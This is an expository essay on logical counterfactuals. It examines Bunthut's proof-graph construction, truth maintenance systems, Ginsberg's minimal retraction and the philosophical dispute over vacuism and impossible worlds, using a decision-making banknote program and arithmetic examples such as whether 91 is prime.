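Bunthut starts from an unusual version of logic in which every step has exactly one premise. Hobson designed this logic with logical counterfactuals in mind (*Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs, Part 1*, 2019). The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or", ⊤ is a statement that is always true, and ⊥ is one that is always false. Each rule lets us replace either side of ≡ with the other, anywhere inside a longer statement.

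| Rule | What we can do with it |
|---|---|
| α ≡ ¬¬α | Add or remove a double negation |
| α ∧ β ≡ β ∧ α | Swap the two sides of an "and" |
| (α ∧ β) ∧ γ ≡ α ∧ (β ∧ γ) | Move brackets |
| ¬α ∧ ¬β ≡ ¬(α ∨ β) | Exchange "neither" and "not either" |
| α ∧ ⊤ ≡ α | Add or drop a ⊤ |
| ¬α ∨ α ≡ ⊤ | Exchange "α or not α" and ⊤ |
| ⊥ ≡ ¬⊤ | Exchange ⊥ and "not ⊤" |
| α ∧ (β ∨ γ) ≡ (α ∧ β) ∨ (α ∧ γ) | Multiply out |
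| ⊥ ∧ α ≡ ⊥ | Reduce an "and" that contains ⊥ to ⊥ |
| α ≡ α ∧ α | Make or merge copies |

Steps that normally need two premises now work on a single line that contains both. "α implies β" is shorthand for ¬α ∨ β. Given α ∧ (¬α ∨ β), we multiply out to get (α ∧ ¬α) ∨ (α ∧ β). The first half is a contradiction and drops out, which leaves α ∧ β. Because every step is reversible, we can then copy the result, run the rest of the line backwards until it is ⊤ again, and drop the ⊤. Hobson uses this trick to show that we can reach every tautology (a statement true by its logical form alone) from ⊤ by applying the rules. To cover a theory such as arithmetic, we add a rule for each axiom, making that axiom interchangeable with ⊤.

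A proof is now a walk from ⊤ to the statement it proves, through an infinite undirected graph with one node for every statement in the language. Hobson compares finding a proof to finding a way through an infinite maze.

### Cutting every route

Bunthut's construction blocks all the walks to a conclusion at once, then opens a new one from the supposition.

1. Choose a conclusion e.
2. Choose a set C of statements such that every proof of e passes through at least one of them. C must not contain e or any surplus members. If we left out any member, some proof of e would get past.
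3. Let B be all the statements that have a proof avoiding C. These are the facts that we keep.
4. Let G contain the members of C and their negations.
5. Wherever one step leads from a statement in B to a statement in G, bar that step. The bar applies throughout the graph to that rule with those particular statements substituted into it.
6. For each member of C, choose either the statement itself or its negation. This choice is called f. Add rules that make each chosen statement interchangeable with ⊤.
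7. See which statements we can now reach from ⊤. If we can reach e but not ⊥, then "if f(C), then e" is true. If we can reach ¬e but not ⊥, then "if f(C), then ¬e" is true.

Step 5 corresponds to deleting an equation in a causal model, and step 6 to putting a new value in its place.

We can test this on a small theory of the banknote program. Let R be "the program returns 1", P "the owner gets ten dollars" and M "7 × 13 = 91". The theory has three rules of its own: R ≡ ⊤, P ≡ R and M ≡ ⊤. To keep the graph simple, we allow double negation and ⊥ ≡ ¬⊤ but leave out "and" and "or" for now.

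The shortest proof of P goes from ⊤ to R to P. If we only added the supposition that R is false, we would reach a contradiction at once. ⊤ would lead to ¬R, and the old rule R ≡ ⊤ would turn ¬R into ¬⊤, which is ⊥. So we have to choose C and bar some steps.

C cannot be R alone, because the walk from ⊤ through ¬¬⊤, ¬¬R and ¬¬P to P never visits R, and a similar walk passes through ¬¬¬¬R. We therefore let C contain R and every version of R with an even number of negations in front. B then contains ⊤, M and statements such as ¬¬M. The only way to step from B into G is to replace ⊤ with R, so we bar the rule R ≡ ⊤ everywhere.

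We now negate every member of C. We can then follow the graph from ⊤ to ¬R, and from ¬R to ¬P by the remaining rule P ≡ R. We conclude that if the program had not returned 1, the owner would not get ten dollars.

That verdict counts only if ⊥ is unreachable, which it is. If R and P are false and M is true, each remaining rule connects two statements with the same truth value: P with R, M with ⊤, and ¬R with ⊤. A walk from ⊤ therefore visits only true statements and never reaches ⊥. M also remains provable, as locality requires, although the definition gives no verdict on M because C doesn't block the proofs of M.

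A careless choice of f brings the contradiction back. For example, if we negate R but keep ¬¬R, then ⊤ leads to ¬¬R. Since ¬R is now interchangeable with ⊤, ¬¬R becomes ¬⊤, which is ⊥. So ⊤ leads to ⊥, and by the definition, no conditional with that supposition is true.

### Choosing where to cut

The set {R, ¬¬P} also meets every condition on C. Any proof of P must reach it from one of these two statements, and the set needs both. But ¬¬R now belongs to B, because we can prove it without passing through R or ¬¬P. The step from ¬¬R to ¬¬P uses the rule P ≡ R, which made the payoff depend on the output, so we have to bar that rule everywhere. We can then no longer get from ¬R to ¬P, even though we have supposed the same thing about R and asked about the same conclusion.

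The theory also treats the output as an axiom, whereas a real program's output follows from its code. Let W be "the code tells the program to return 1". We replace the axiom R with two axioms, W and ¬W ∨ R. The second means that if the code tells the program to return 1, it does. We then bring back the rules for "and" and "or", suppose ¬R, and leave all these rules in force. The walk goes as follows.

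1. ⊤
2. ¬W ∨ R, which is an axiom
3. ¬¬(¬W ∨ R), by double negation
4. ¬(¬¬W ∧ ¬R), by the rule for "neither"
5. ¬(¬¬W ∧ ⊤), because we supposed ¬R
6. ¬¬¬W, by dropping ⊤
7. ¬W, by double negation
8. ¬⊤, because W is an axiom
9. ⊥

To avoid this, we have to place C so that the bars fall on one of the two axioms. If they fall on W, we are supposing that the program had different code, and if they fall on ¬W ∨ R, that the same code gave a different output. These suppositions are very different for anyone deciding what the program should do, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

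The construction defines a conditional for a whole set C and a choice f, but we want to suppose something about one statement, such as R, and Bunthut found no rule that picks C and f from it. Bunthut hoped to narrow the choices, perhaps by looking at what game theory needs, until all those remaining gave the same answer, but allowed that a single supposition might not determine an answer without more context. Bunthut acknowledged that the method wasn't usable yet, but suggested that something similar might explain why briefly run logical inductors, which assign probabilities to unproved statements, often give sensible answers about impossible suppositions.

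A commenter working on a similar problem for programming languages thought there was no need to restrict each step to one premise. In a hypergraph, a single edge can join several premises to a conclusion, so the graph can directly distinguish "both of these" from "either of these". Bunthut replied that representing such steps was never the obstacle. With one premise per step, everything beyond C must have come through C, whereas a step with several premises could combine something derived from the supposition with something from B.

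I don't think the restriction achieves this. Hobson's logic allows any number of premises on one line, and the nine-line walk above does what Bunthut wanted to prevent. It uses the supposition ¬R in its fifth line and the established fact W in its eighth. So the hypergraph would lose nothing and would make the combinations easier to see, but we would still have to choose C ourselves.

### Graphs of what the agent has worked out

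Another proposal avoids the problem by including in the graph only what a particular agent knows explicitly, meaning what it has already worked out or could read off with negligible effort. The agent can add suppositions, using specially marked edges to keep their consequences separate from established facts. The one condition, called the epistemic criterion, is that a supposition is allowed only while the agent does not know it to be false.

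The proposal's example is the number 3871. An agent that doesn't know whether 3871 is prime can suppose that it is, and conclude that 3 × 3871, or 11613, is not prime. This conclusion is correct but doesn't test the proposal, because 11613 is a multiple of 3 and so isn't prime whether or not 3871 is.

The number of divisors is a better test. If 3871 were prime, 11613 would have exactly four divisors: 1, 3, 3871 and 11613. In fact 3871 is 7 × 7 × 79, so 11613 has twelve. A short argument from the supposition therefore gives a false answer, four, that we would still call the right answer to the counterfactual question. The supposition also doesn't change the value of 2 + 2, because the agent has no derivation that connects it to whether 3871 is prime.

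The agent may soon have to revise its answer. Suppose it tests 3871 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn. The first three divisions leave remainders, but the fourth gives exactly 553. The agent now knows that 3871 is not prime, so it removes the supposition that it is, along with the claims that depended on that supposition alone. It drops the claim that 11613 has exactly four divisors but keeps the claim that 11613 is not prime, which has other support.

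The criterion is harder to apply to an agent that has 7 × 553 = 3871 stored in a table but has never asked whether 3871 is prime. It requires a supposition to be consistent with what the agent knows, and then explains this as the agent not explicitly knowing the supposition to be false. The supposition that 3871 is prime meets the second condition but not the first, because the agent doesn't yet know it is false, but what the agent knows contradicts it in one step. If we require full logical consistency, an agent that knows the axioms of arithmetic can't suppose anything those axioms refute, including that 3871 is prime. If we only require that the agent hasn't noticed the conflict, we allow suppositions that are one step from contradiction, and we have to explain why the agent doesn't take that step.

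The criterion's author thinks suppositions of this kind are all an agent needs to make decisions. While the banknote program is still deliberating, it can suppose that it returns 0 and then suppose that it returns 1. Once it has decided, the supposition that it would have returned the other digit is no longer valid. This seems a natural description of deliberation, provided the program doesn't work out its output before comparing the payoffs.

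The criterion fits other uses of counterfactuals less well. After seeing in the log that the program returned 1, the owner might wonder how much money it would have made by returning 0. The criterion makes this supposition invalid for the owner, although the program could reason about it a minute earlier. Reviewers know how a decision turned out, so the criterion excludes most of the questions they would ask.

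### Truth maintenance

Programmers kept graphs of what a system had derived, and removed parts of them, long before anyone applied the idea to logical counterfactuals. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) traces the general technique to Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at MIT. Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a separate module that keeps track of beliefs for a problem-solving program.

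The module records each inference the program makes as a justification, which lists all the premises of that step. A statement with two proofs therefore has two justifications. Doyle's system treats a statement as believed if at least one of its justifications is valid. It does not accept circular support, so two statements can't be believed only because of each other. When a contradiction appears, the system traces the justifications back to the assumptions behind it and retracts one of them. These rules deal with three of the difficulties we met with 91, namely steps with several premises, statements with several proofs, and loops.

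Doyle's system must always have a single consistent set of beliefs, so if two assumptions conflict, it can work with either one but can't consider both side by side. In *An Assumption-based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) argues that this is too cautious. If A and B conflict, a system should avoid inferences that use both, but it can still reason from each separately.

De Kleer's own system labels each statement with every minimal set of assumptions from which it follows. If one step has several premises, the system merges a set of assumptions from each. If a statement has several justifications, its label may contain several sets, any one of which is sufficient. The system also keeps a list of sets that lead to contradiction, which de Kleer calls nogoods, and removes from the labels any set that contains one.

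In de Kleer's example, b follows from assumption A, d follows from assumption C, and e follows from A and C together. The program then finds that b and d contradict each other.

| Statement | Label before the contradiction | Label after it |
|---|---|---|
| b | {A} | {A} |
| d | {C} | {C} |
| e | {A, C} | none |

The set {A, C} is now a nogood, so e loses its only support, but b and d are unaffected. The module treats statements as symbols without internal structure and follows only the justifications that the problem solver has given it, so it doesn't derive every statement from the contradiction, as classical logic would allow. It also doesn't derive ¬¬R from R unless the problem solver supplies that step.

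This handles 3871 better. Let H be the assumption that 3871 is prime, and treat the arithmetic that leads from H to "11613 has exactly four divisors" as given. The label of that conclusion is {H}. The agent then finds that 7 × 553 = 3871. If it records this product as another assumption, D, the system adds {H, D} to its nogoods but keeps the label {H}. The agent knows that 3871 is not prime, but it can still find out what would follow if it were by looking at the conclusions that depend on H without D.

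But if the agent records the product as a premise, which holds in every context, then H alone leads to a contradiction. {H} becomes a nogood, and the claim about four divisors loses its support. The epistemic criterion gives the same result, but here it follows from the decision to record the product as a premise.

Filing everything as an assumption doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could then also give up 3 × 3871 = 11613, and it could no longer tell which arithmetic to keep when it supposes H. With n assumptions, there are up to 2ⁿ sets to choose from. De Kleer's labels make it easy to look up what follows from any of these sets, but someone still has to choose the set, as Tao did when he excluded Heegner's methods from the tenth-discriminant exercise.

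### Giving up as little as possible

The computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg proposed evaluating a counterfactual by retracting as few facts as possible to make the rest consistent with the supposition. He described this method in *Counterfactuals* (1984), a Stanford report that he later turned into a journal article (1986).

Ginsberg illustrates the method with a pair of sentences from the philosopher W. V. Quine. In the first, if Julius Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb. In the second, he would have used catapults. Ginsberg's knowledge base records that Caesar was not in command, that he was ruthless, and that he had Roman weapons. It also contains rules that a ruthless commander in Korea uses the bomb, that a commander with Roman weapons uses catapults, and that nobody uses both.

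Ginsberg first changes "Caesar was in command" from false to unknown. He then looks for the smallest set of other facts he must make unknown for the supposition to be consistent. Finally, he marks the supposition true and works out the consequences. The rules don't allow Caesar to be both ruthless and equipped with Roman weapons, so Ginsberg has to make one of these facts unknown. Caesar uses the bomb if the sacrificed fact is his weapons, and catapults if it is his ruthlessness. Both retractions are minimal, and Ginsberg says he has no method for choosing consistently between them.

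The user can settle the matter by protecting some facts from retraction. If we protect the Roman weapons, we get catapults. If we protect both facts, the supposition has no consistent version, and both of Quine's sentences are vacuously true because nothing contradicts them. So Ginsberg's method becomes vacuist when the protected facts rule out the supposition. He also proves that in ordinary logic his account is formally identical to Lewis's account of the most similar possible worlds, which treats impossible suppositions the same way.

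Protecting the axioms of arithmetic also protects everything they imply, so supposing that 91 is prime leads to the same problem as the Caesar example with both facts protected. To get a useful answer, we would have to give up some of the axioms, and we would face the same kind of choice as in the Caesar example. The banknote program also presents this choice, between W and ¬W ∨ R. Minimal retraction allows us to suppose either that the code was different or that the code behaved differently.

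Engineers who diagnose faulty circuits often face this kind of choice. *Applications of nonmonotonic logic to diagnosis* (Jackson, 1989) describes a circuit that should add 1, 0 and 1 to get a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1, but gives a sum digit of 1 and a carry of 0. The wrong sum means that gate X1 or X2 is faulty. The wrong carry means that X1, A2 or O1 is faulty. In Raymond Reiter's theory, a diagnosis is a set of components that includes at least one from each group of suspects and has no surplus members. The possible diagnoses here are {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}.

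Bunthut's C has the same form. Each proof of e is a group of statements. C must include at least one statement from every group, and removing any statement from C must leave some group without one. So we should expect several valid choices of C, just as there are several valid diagnoses. But an engineer can take another measurement to find which gate is broken, and a program that de Kleer wrote with Brian Williams picks the most informative measurement. A minimal cut through a set of proofs doesn't correspond to anything broken, so no further measurement can identify the right one.

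### The same arithmetic, written differently

Minimal retraction also depends on how the agent has written down its knowledge. Suppose an agent is asked to imagine that 7 × 13 is not 91, without retracting any facts about addition. It has stored the seven times table as 7 × 0 = 0 and thirteen separate steps, from 7 × 1 = 7 × 0 + 7 up to 7 × 13 = 7 × 12 + 7. Retracting any one of the fourteen statements about the table makes the supposition consistent with the rest, so there are fourteen minimal retractions. If the agent gives up the last step, the products up to 7 × 12 = 84 stay the same. If it gives up the first step instead, 7 × 1 is no longer 7 and every later product in the table changes too.

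An agent could instead store the thirteen steps as one general rule, 7 × (b + 1) = 7 × b + 7. It then has only two statements it could give up, the rule and 7 × 0 = 0, and if it gives up the rule, 7 × 0 = 0 is all it knows about the table. An agent that has memorised the fourteen products, from 7 × 0 = 0 to 7 × 13 = 91, need only give up the last one. All three agents believe the same things about these fourteen products, but they disagree about what else would change if one product were different.

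*On the Semantics of Counterfactuals* (Jackson 1989) avoids this sensitivity by always giving logically equivalent theories the same counterfactual consequences. For everyday facts this looks like an improvement, since it shouldn't matter how we phrase what we know about Caesar. In arithmetic, however, it would keep us from using information we need about which results come from which. Given ordinary addition, the list of fourteen products is logically equivalent to the list of steps that generates them, but only the second list records that 7 × 13 comes from 7 × 12.

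An inference graph has to depend on how the facts are written, because nothing else gives them an order of dependence. Much of that order is accidental. An agent may have reached 91 through 7 × 12 because somebody taught it the tables in that order, or through 70 + 21 because that was quicker at the time.

An agent that knows more may have to give up more to suppose something false. If it knows 91 only as 7 × 13, it can suppose that 91 is prime by giving up that product and whatever led to it. If it has also learned that 2⁹⁰ leaves remainder 64 on division by 91, it can still refute the supposition. It must then also give up either this calculation, which disturbs the powers of 2, or Fermat's little theorem, which applies to every prime. The epistemic criterion avoids this problem by giving no answer to either agent, since both know that 91 is not prime. Minimal retraction can give both agents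 an answer if they leave enough of their arithmetic unprotected, but the answer changes when an agent learns one more true fact about 91.

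## Impossible worlds and the dispute over empty truth

Most philosophers evaluate a counterfactual by looking at other worlds, not by editing what an agent has stored. If this approach worked for arithmetic, the answer would not depend on whether the agent had stored the seven times table as one rule or as fourteen products.

A possible world is a complete way things could have been. Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 proposed versions of the rule that "If A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true at all the closest possible worlds where A is true. The closest worlds are those most similar to ours in the relevant respects. To decide whether a passenger would have been late if she had missed her bus, we check whether she is late in the worlds most like ours where she missed it.

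The rule gives strange results when A is impossible. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried repeatedly to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that nobody can do this. Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, contrasted two sentences about Hobbes, which run roughly as follows:

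- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in South America would have cared.
- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in South America would not have cared.

The first sounds false and the second true. But there is no possible world where Hobbes squares the circle, so no such world can be a counterexample to either sentence. Both therefore pass the test, just as "every unicorn is gentle" and "every unicorn is vicious" are both true because there are no unicorns. Any claim about what the banknote program would have earned by returning the other digit is true for the same reason.

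Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends vacuism and shows that it does not depend on how we measure closeness between worlds. The argument assumes that the truth of "if A, then B" depends only on which possible worlds make A true and which of those also make B true. If A is impossible, both sets of worlds are empty for any B, so all counterpossibles have the same truth value. "If A, then A" is surely true even when A is impossible, so that value must be "true". A theory that avoids this result must use more than possible worlds, or not use worlds at all.

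### Adding worlds where logic fails

Nolan keeps the rule about closest worlds but lets it range over impossible worlds too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* describes these informally as ways things could not have been. Using them does not require believing that such places exist. As Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles*, points out, most metaphysicians treat worlds as abstract objects, such as sets of sentences, and a set of sentences can easily be inconsistent. (Logicians also use impossible worlds to describe what a reasoner has not yet ruled out.)

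At a possible world, the parts of a sentence determine whether the whole is true, so "P and Q" is true exactly when both P and Q are true. No such rule applies at an impossible world, where the model just lists the true sentences. In *Counterpossibles, Consequence and Context*, Nolan holds that for any propositions that could not all be true together, there is an impossible world where exactly those are true.

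This is why explosion fails. The classical argument infers "P or Q" from P, then uses not-P to infer Q. An impossible world can list both P and not-P without listing "P or Q", which blocks the first step. Another world can list all three without listing Q, which blocks the second. Similarly, a world where 2 + 2 = 5 need not be one where 0 = 1.

But there are so many impossible worlds that a counterfactual's truth depends almost entirely on which ones count as closest. They include worlds where Hobbes squares the circle and the children care, as well as worlds where he squares it and the children turn into teapots. The second Hobbes sentence is true, and the first false, only if worlds where he squares it and the children know and care nothing about geometry are closer than either of these kinds.

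Nolan considered a condition called the Strangeness of Impossibility, under which every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible world. If A is possible, the closest worlds where A is true are then all possible, so adding impossible worlds doesn't change how ordinary counterfactuals behave. Nolan was tempted by the condition but did not adopt it, and Kocurek describes an example by David Vander Laan that counts against it.

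In the example, a student's program searches for a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The conditional "if the program printed this, Peano arithmetic would be consistent" seems false. But the program could print it, because the computer could malfunction, so under Nolan's condition we must consider only possible worlds. Peano arithmetic is consistent at all of them, which makes the conditional true. To make it false, we have to treat a world where the computer works and arithmetic is inconsistent as closer to the actual world than one where the computer is broken.

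The same choice affects the banknote program. Its machine could output 0 because of a hardware fault or because somebody had changed the code. If the program supposes only that the machine outputs 0, then under Nolan's condition it considers worlds like these, and never one where the unchanged code correctly returns 0.

### Layers of impossibility

Treating all impossible worlds as equally lawless seems to discard more logic than necessary. Philosophers commonly hold that water is necessarily H₂O, but someone who supposes that it is some other substance can still use ordinary logic. Huang and Wen (2026) formalize this idea in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* with a system called SCP.

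In models of SCP, each world is either normal, meaning that classical logic holds there, or anti-logical, meaning that the model specifies its true sentences one by one. Some normal worlds are metaphysically impossible, such as those where water is not H₂O. SCP uses a selection function f instead of closeness. Given a normal world w and a supposition A, f(w, A) is the set of worlds that matter for supposing A at w, and "if A, then B" is true at w if B is true at all of them. A stronger system, SCP1, adds constraints to the models.

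| Constraint | System |
|---|---|
| A is true at every selected world | SCP and SCP1 |
| If A is metaphysically possible, so is every selected world | SCP and SCP1 |
| If A is logically possible, every selected world is normal | SCP and SCP1 |
| Every normal world is logically possible relative to every other | SCP1 only |
| f always selects at least one world | SCP1 only |

The third constraint is a version of Nolan's condition that draws the line at logical possibility. It preserves ordinary deduction for logically possible suppositions, so if a supposition leads to several conclusions, it also leads to whatever follows from them. For metaphysically possible suppositions, metaphysical truths also still hold, so water would still be H₂O if someone had missed the bus.

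Contradictions and other logically impossible suppositions no longer imply every conclusion. Metaphysical truths can also fail when the supposition is metaphysically impossible. This creates a problem for one of Huang and Wen's own examples, that if gold had atomic number 50 it would still be a metal. Classical logic holds at the selected worlds, but it does not imply that gold is a metal, so f has to select worlds where it is one.

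Huang and Wen added the last constraint in the table because SCP lets f select no worlds, which would make a counterpossible vacuously true. But SCP1 doesn't exclude vacuism either, because it permits false counterpossibles without requiring any. A model may contain one absurd anti-logical world at which every sentence is true, and f may select only that world for every logically impossible supposition. The model then meets all five constraints, and every conditional with such a supposition is true. Stalnaker used a world like this in 1968 to get the vacuist result.

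Another weakness of both systems is that they don't require f(w, A) to include w when A is already true at w. So A and "if A, then B" can both be true while B is false, which would be a problem for an agent. Nolan's 1997 logic has an extra condition that prevents this.

Huang and Wen prove that their axioms are sound and complete, so the axioms yield all the valid inferences and no others. They also prove that the systems are decidable. Any formula that is not valid fails in some finite model, which they build by merging worlds that agree on a finite list of relevant formulas. A program can therefore settle whether any given formula is valid. But a valid formula holds whatever f selects, so this procedure doesn't settle whether a particular counterpossible is true, which depends on the f that the user supplies.

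It is also unclear which layer a false arithmetical statement belongs to. SCP's language treats "91 is prime" as a single unit, and classical logic alone does not refute it. On this reading it can be true at a normal world, as "water is not H₂O" can. But a normal world where 91 is prime must give up either 7 × 13 = 91 or the definition of a prime. f has to select which, and the user of minimal retraction faces the same choice.

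Huang and Wen take the other option for squaring the circle and stipulate that it is logically impossible. If we do the same for "91 is prime", the selected worlds are anti-logical, and even "91 is prime and odd" doesn't guarantee "91 is prime". The banknote program needs something between these worlds, which guarantee none of classical logic, and the other layer, which keeps all of it. Huang and Wen leave the finer structure of the anti-logical worlds to future work.

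### Williamson's arguments and the replies

Williamson thinks accepting impossible worlds means making large theoretical sacrifices to protect some mistaken intuitions. Berto, French and colleagues (2017) reply to him in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, and Kocurek's survey describes much of the exchange.

Williamson relies on the principle that if A cannot be true without B, then if A were true, B would be true. For example, purple cats must be coloured, so if cats were purple, they would be coloured. But an impossible A cannot be true without B, whatever B is, so the principle implies vacuism. Berto and colleagues reply that the principle holds whenever A is possible, and that it looks obvious because of such cases. This seems a fair answer, since people don't find the principle obvious by considering impossible cases, such as Hobbes squaring the circle.

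Williamson also uses the principle in explaining our knowledge of what is possible, which he bases on our ability to evaluate counterfactuals. On his account, A is impossible exactly when supposing A leads to a contradiction. Berto and colleagues can keep most of this account by saying that A is impossible exactly when supposing A leads to something impossible, without adding that an impossible supposition leads to everything.

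Williamson also objects that his opponents lose too much logic. Lewis held that if B follows from A's consequences, then B is also a consequence of A. Even the simplest cases of this principle seem to fail under some impossible suppositions. Suppose that Priya and Quinn would both have been sad if every inference from "P and Q" to P had failed. To conclude that Priya would have been sad, we have to use the rule we just supposed to fail. Nolan accepts that almost no principle survives every such supposition. Berto and colleagues try to recover a useful logic by restricting which worlds can be close. Williamson regards such restrictions as patches on a previously simple theory.

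A related dispute is about whether two names for the same thing can always be swapped in a counterfactual. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, so if a rocket would have hit Hesperus, it would have hit Phosphorus. Williamson thinks we can always swap names like this. But swapping then also implies that if Hesperus were not Phosphorus, Hesperus would still be Phosphorus, because it would still be Hesperus. Berto and colleagues allow swapping only when the supposition is possible. Kocurek prefers to allow it only when the supposition leaves the identity in place, which gives one rule for all counterfactuals.

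Any theory of logical counterfactuals needs some restriction like this. "7 × 13" and "91" name the same number, so if we could always swap them, supposing that 7 × 13 is not 91 would mean supposing that 91 is not 91.

In Williamson's best-known example, someone answers "11" when asked for 5 + 7. It seems false that if 5 + 7 were 13, the answer would have been right. But Williamson points out that repeated subtraction would then give 0 = 1, so if the person had given 0 right answers, they would have given 1. Berto and colleagues reply that Williamson has assumed that the rest of arithmetic stays fixed, although the supposition may give us reason to change it. He would first have to show that the conversation requires us to hold it fixed.

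Proof by contradiction is a hard case for defenders of impossible worlds. To show that there is no largest prime, we suppose that p is the largest and consider p! + 1, where p! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to p. No prime up to p divides p! + 1, so if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime. But p! + 1 is larger than p, so if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would also be composite. Mathematicians accept both conditionals, but a theory that lets arithmetic fail at the closest worlds might make one of them false. Berto and colleagues answer that in these proofs we hold the rest of mathematics fixed. Williamson finds it suspicious that we can hardly hear the conditionals as false even outside such proofs.

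Dickson (2022), in *Against Vacuism*, suggests that the two sides are doing different things. A proof by contradiction tests whether a supposition is true, while in the Hobbes sentences we take the supposition for granted and consider what would follow. This distinction fits the banknote program well. The program's choice will settle whether it returns 0, and to choose, it needs to work out what it would earn.

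Williamson also has an explanation of why some counterpossibles seem false. When we accept "if A, then B", we habitually reject "if A, then not-B". The habit is reliable for possible suppositions but misleads us about impossible ones. He gives the example "If 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too", which seems false because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But 289 is 3 × 96 + 1, so if it were a multiple of 3, then 1 would be too, and so would every whole number, including 290. This argument is as good as the first but takes longer to find. Williamson compares the process to a race, in which we accept whichever conclusion we reach first and reject its opposite.

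Berto and colleagues object by pointing to two conditionals, "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining." These don't sound inconsistent, although the habit Williamson attributes to us should make us reject one of them. Williamson replies that we can override the habit when we reflect. Kocurek worries that this reply makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against Williamson's theory.

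Whether all counterpossibles are true may not matter much to a bounded agent. Williamson insists that a counterpossible can be true without being useful. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, nobody could have used "If Fermat's last theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" as a step in a proof, because nobody was in a position to know that the conditional was true. So a vacuist can still distinguish good suppositional reasoning from bad. But which proof is found first is a poor guide for a program, because that may depend on the order in which the program searches.

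### When a valid argument gives a true conditional

In a later paper, Nolan tries to explain why Williamson's quiz argument seems convincing. In a logic class, a teacher who has derived C from some premises will naturally say that if the premises are true, so is C. In this setting, which Nolan calls the "logic classroom context", a world counts as close when it obeys the laws of logic, and perhaps of mathematics too. Nearly every valid argument then gives a true conditional, so anything follows from an impossible supposition. Nolan thinks Williamson moves us into this context by starting a calculation, and he is more willing than Berto and colleagues to grant that the calculation succeeds there. But it doesn't follow that the sentence it establishes there was also true in the conversation about the quiz.

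Other contexts hold different things fixed. One of Nolan's examples is an old way of doing calculus with a quantity ε that is sometimes zero and sometimes not. Take a car whose speed after t seconds is t². To find its acceleration, we work out how much the speed changes over a further time ε and divide by ε:

((t + ε)² − t²) / ε = (2tε + ε²) / ε = 2t + ε

We divide by ε, assuming it is not zero, and then set it to zero, which leaves the correct answer, 2t. A teacher could ask what the acceleration would be if there were a quantity that was both zero and not zero. A student who used the contradiction to defend some other answer would be wrong. The method works because each assumption is used at a different step of the calculation. Nolan notes that Bryson Brown and Graham Priest proposed a systematic account of this kind of reasoning in 2004.

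In his other example, a mathematician named Avery spends years trying to prove a false conjecture, and his university denies him tenure. His colleagues say that he would have got tenure if he had proved it. They hold fixed the university's rules and the tenure committee's preferences, and give up whatever mathematics rules out the conjecture. If the university had been cutting posts and Avery's teaching had been poor, their claim would have been false.

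Nolan doesn't offer a general account of how context determines closeness. For Avery, he appeals to our skill at working out what a committee would have decided. A programmer who wanted to give a machine that skill would have to say what it consists of.

### Evidence from mathematics and science

Kocurek reports Matthias Jenny's argument that an established branch of mathematics uses counterpossibles. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop, and the validity problem is to determine whether a given formula of first-order logic is true under every interpretation. No algorithm solves either problem in all cases. But we could solve the validity problem if we had the answers to the halting problem. Given a formula, we would write a program that goes through all possible proofs and stops if it finds a proof of that formula. We would then look up whether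 the program stops.

Mathematicians say that validity is decidable relative to halting. Jenny takes this to mean that validity would be decidable if halting were, which is a counterpossible because an algorithm for halting is impossible. If vacuism were correct, every problem would be decidable relative to halting, but some are not. One example is the halting problem for programs that can look up answers to the ordinary halting problem.

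A vacuist can point to the standard definition of relative computability, which contains no counterfactuals. It describes an oracle machine, an idealised program that can request answers to one fixed problem as it runs. It is therefore open to dispute whether Jenny has found the real meaning of relative computability or a helpful way of teaching it. Either way, the definition shows how to reason from an impossible supposition without contradiction. An ordinary algorithm for the halting problem would lead to a contradiction, because we could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. The oracle avoids this by answering questions only about ordinary programs, which cannot consult it.

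Dickson takes another case from the philosopher Peter Tan. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom implied that an electron in the lowest energy state has angular momentum ħ. Experiments gave zero, so physicists rejected the theory. Tan argues that the theory was inconsistent, because it assumed that orbiting electrons both radiate energy and do not. If he is right, the conditional "If Bohr's theory had been true, the angular momentum would have been ħ" is a counterpossible, and Dickson thinks physicists would call the opposite prediction false. As with ε, the useful predictions came from using only some of the assumptions at a time.

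McLoone, Grützner and Stuart, in *Counterpossibles in Science*, ran an experiment on how scientists judge such sentences. Their 86 participants had a background in biology, and half had a doctorate. The researchers showed them the logistic equation, a model of population growth:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the size of the population, r is its growth rate, and K is the carrying capacity, the number of animals that the habitat can support. The equation treats N as changing continuously, so biologists who apply it to rabbits assume that there can be fractions of a living rabbit. The researchers asked participants whether this was possible and in what sense. They then asked them to judge two conditionals about a rabbit population that satisfied the equation's assumptions.

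| What would eventually happen to the population | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Its size would equal the carrying capacity | 51 | 25 |
| It would go extinct | 14 | 54 |

Participants mostly explained their answers by what the equation implies. Nobody who called either conditional true cited the impossibility of fractional rabbits. The researchers also found no significant link between thinking such rabbits are impossible and the verdict on extinction. The second row leaves out 16 people who, according to one part of the paper, answered "I don't know". If we include them, 54 of 84 rejected extinction.

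McLoone and colleagues count "true" as the correct answer to the first conditional and attribute many of the 25 "false" answers to mistakes about the mathematics. The equation implies that any population starting between zero and the carrying capacity, K, approaches K but never reaches it, yet they list this belief among the mistakes. People with doctorates were more likely to answer "false", and those who did so for this reason were right. This supports the researchers' main conclusion that participants were following the mathematics.

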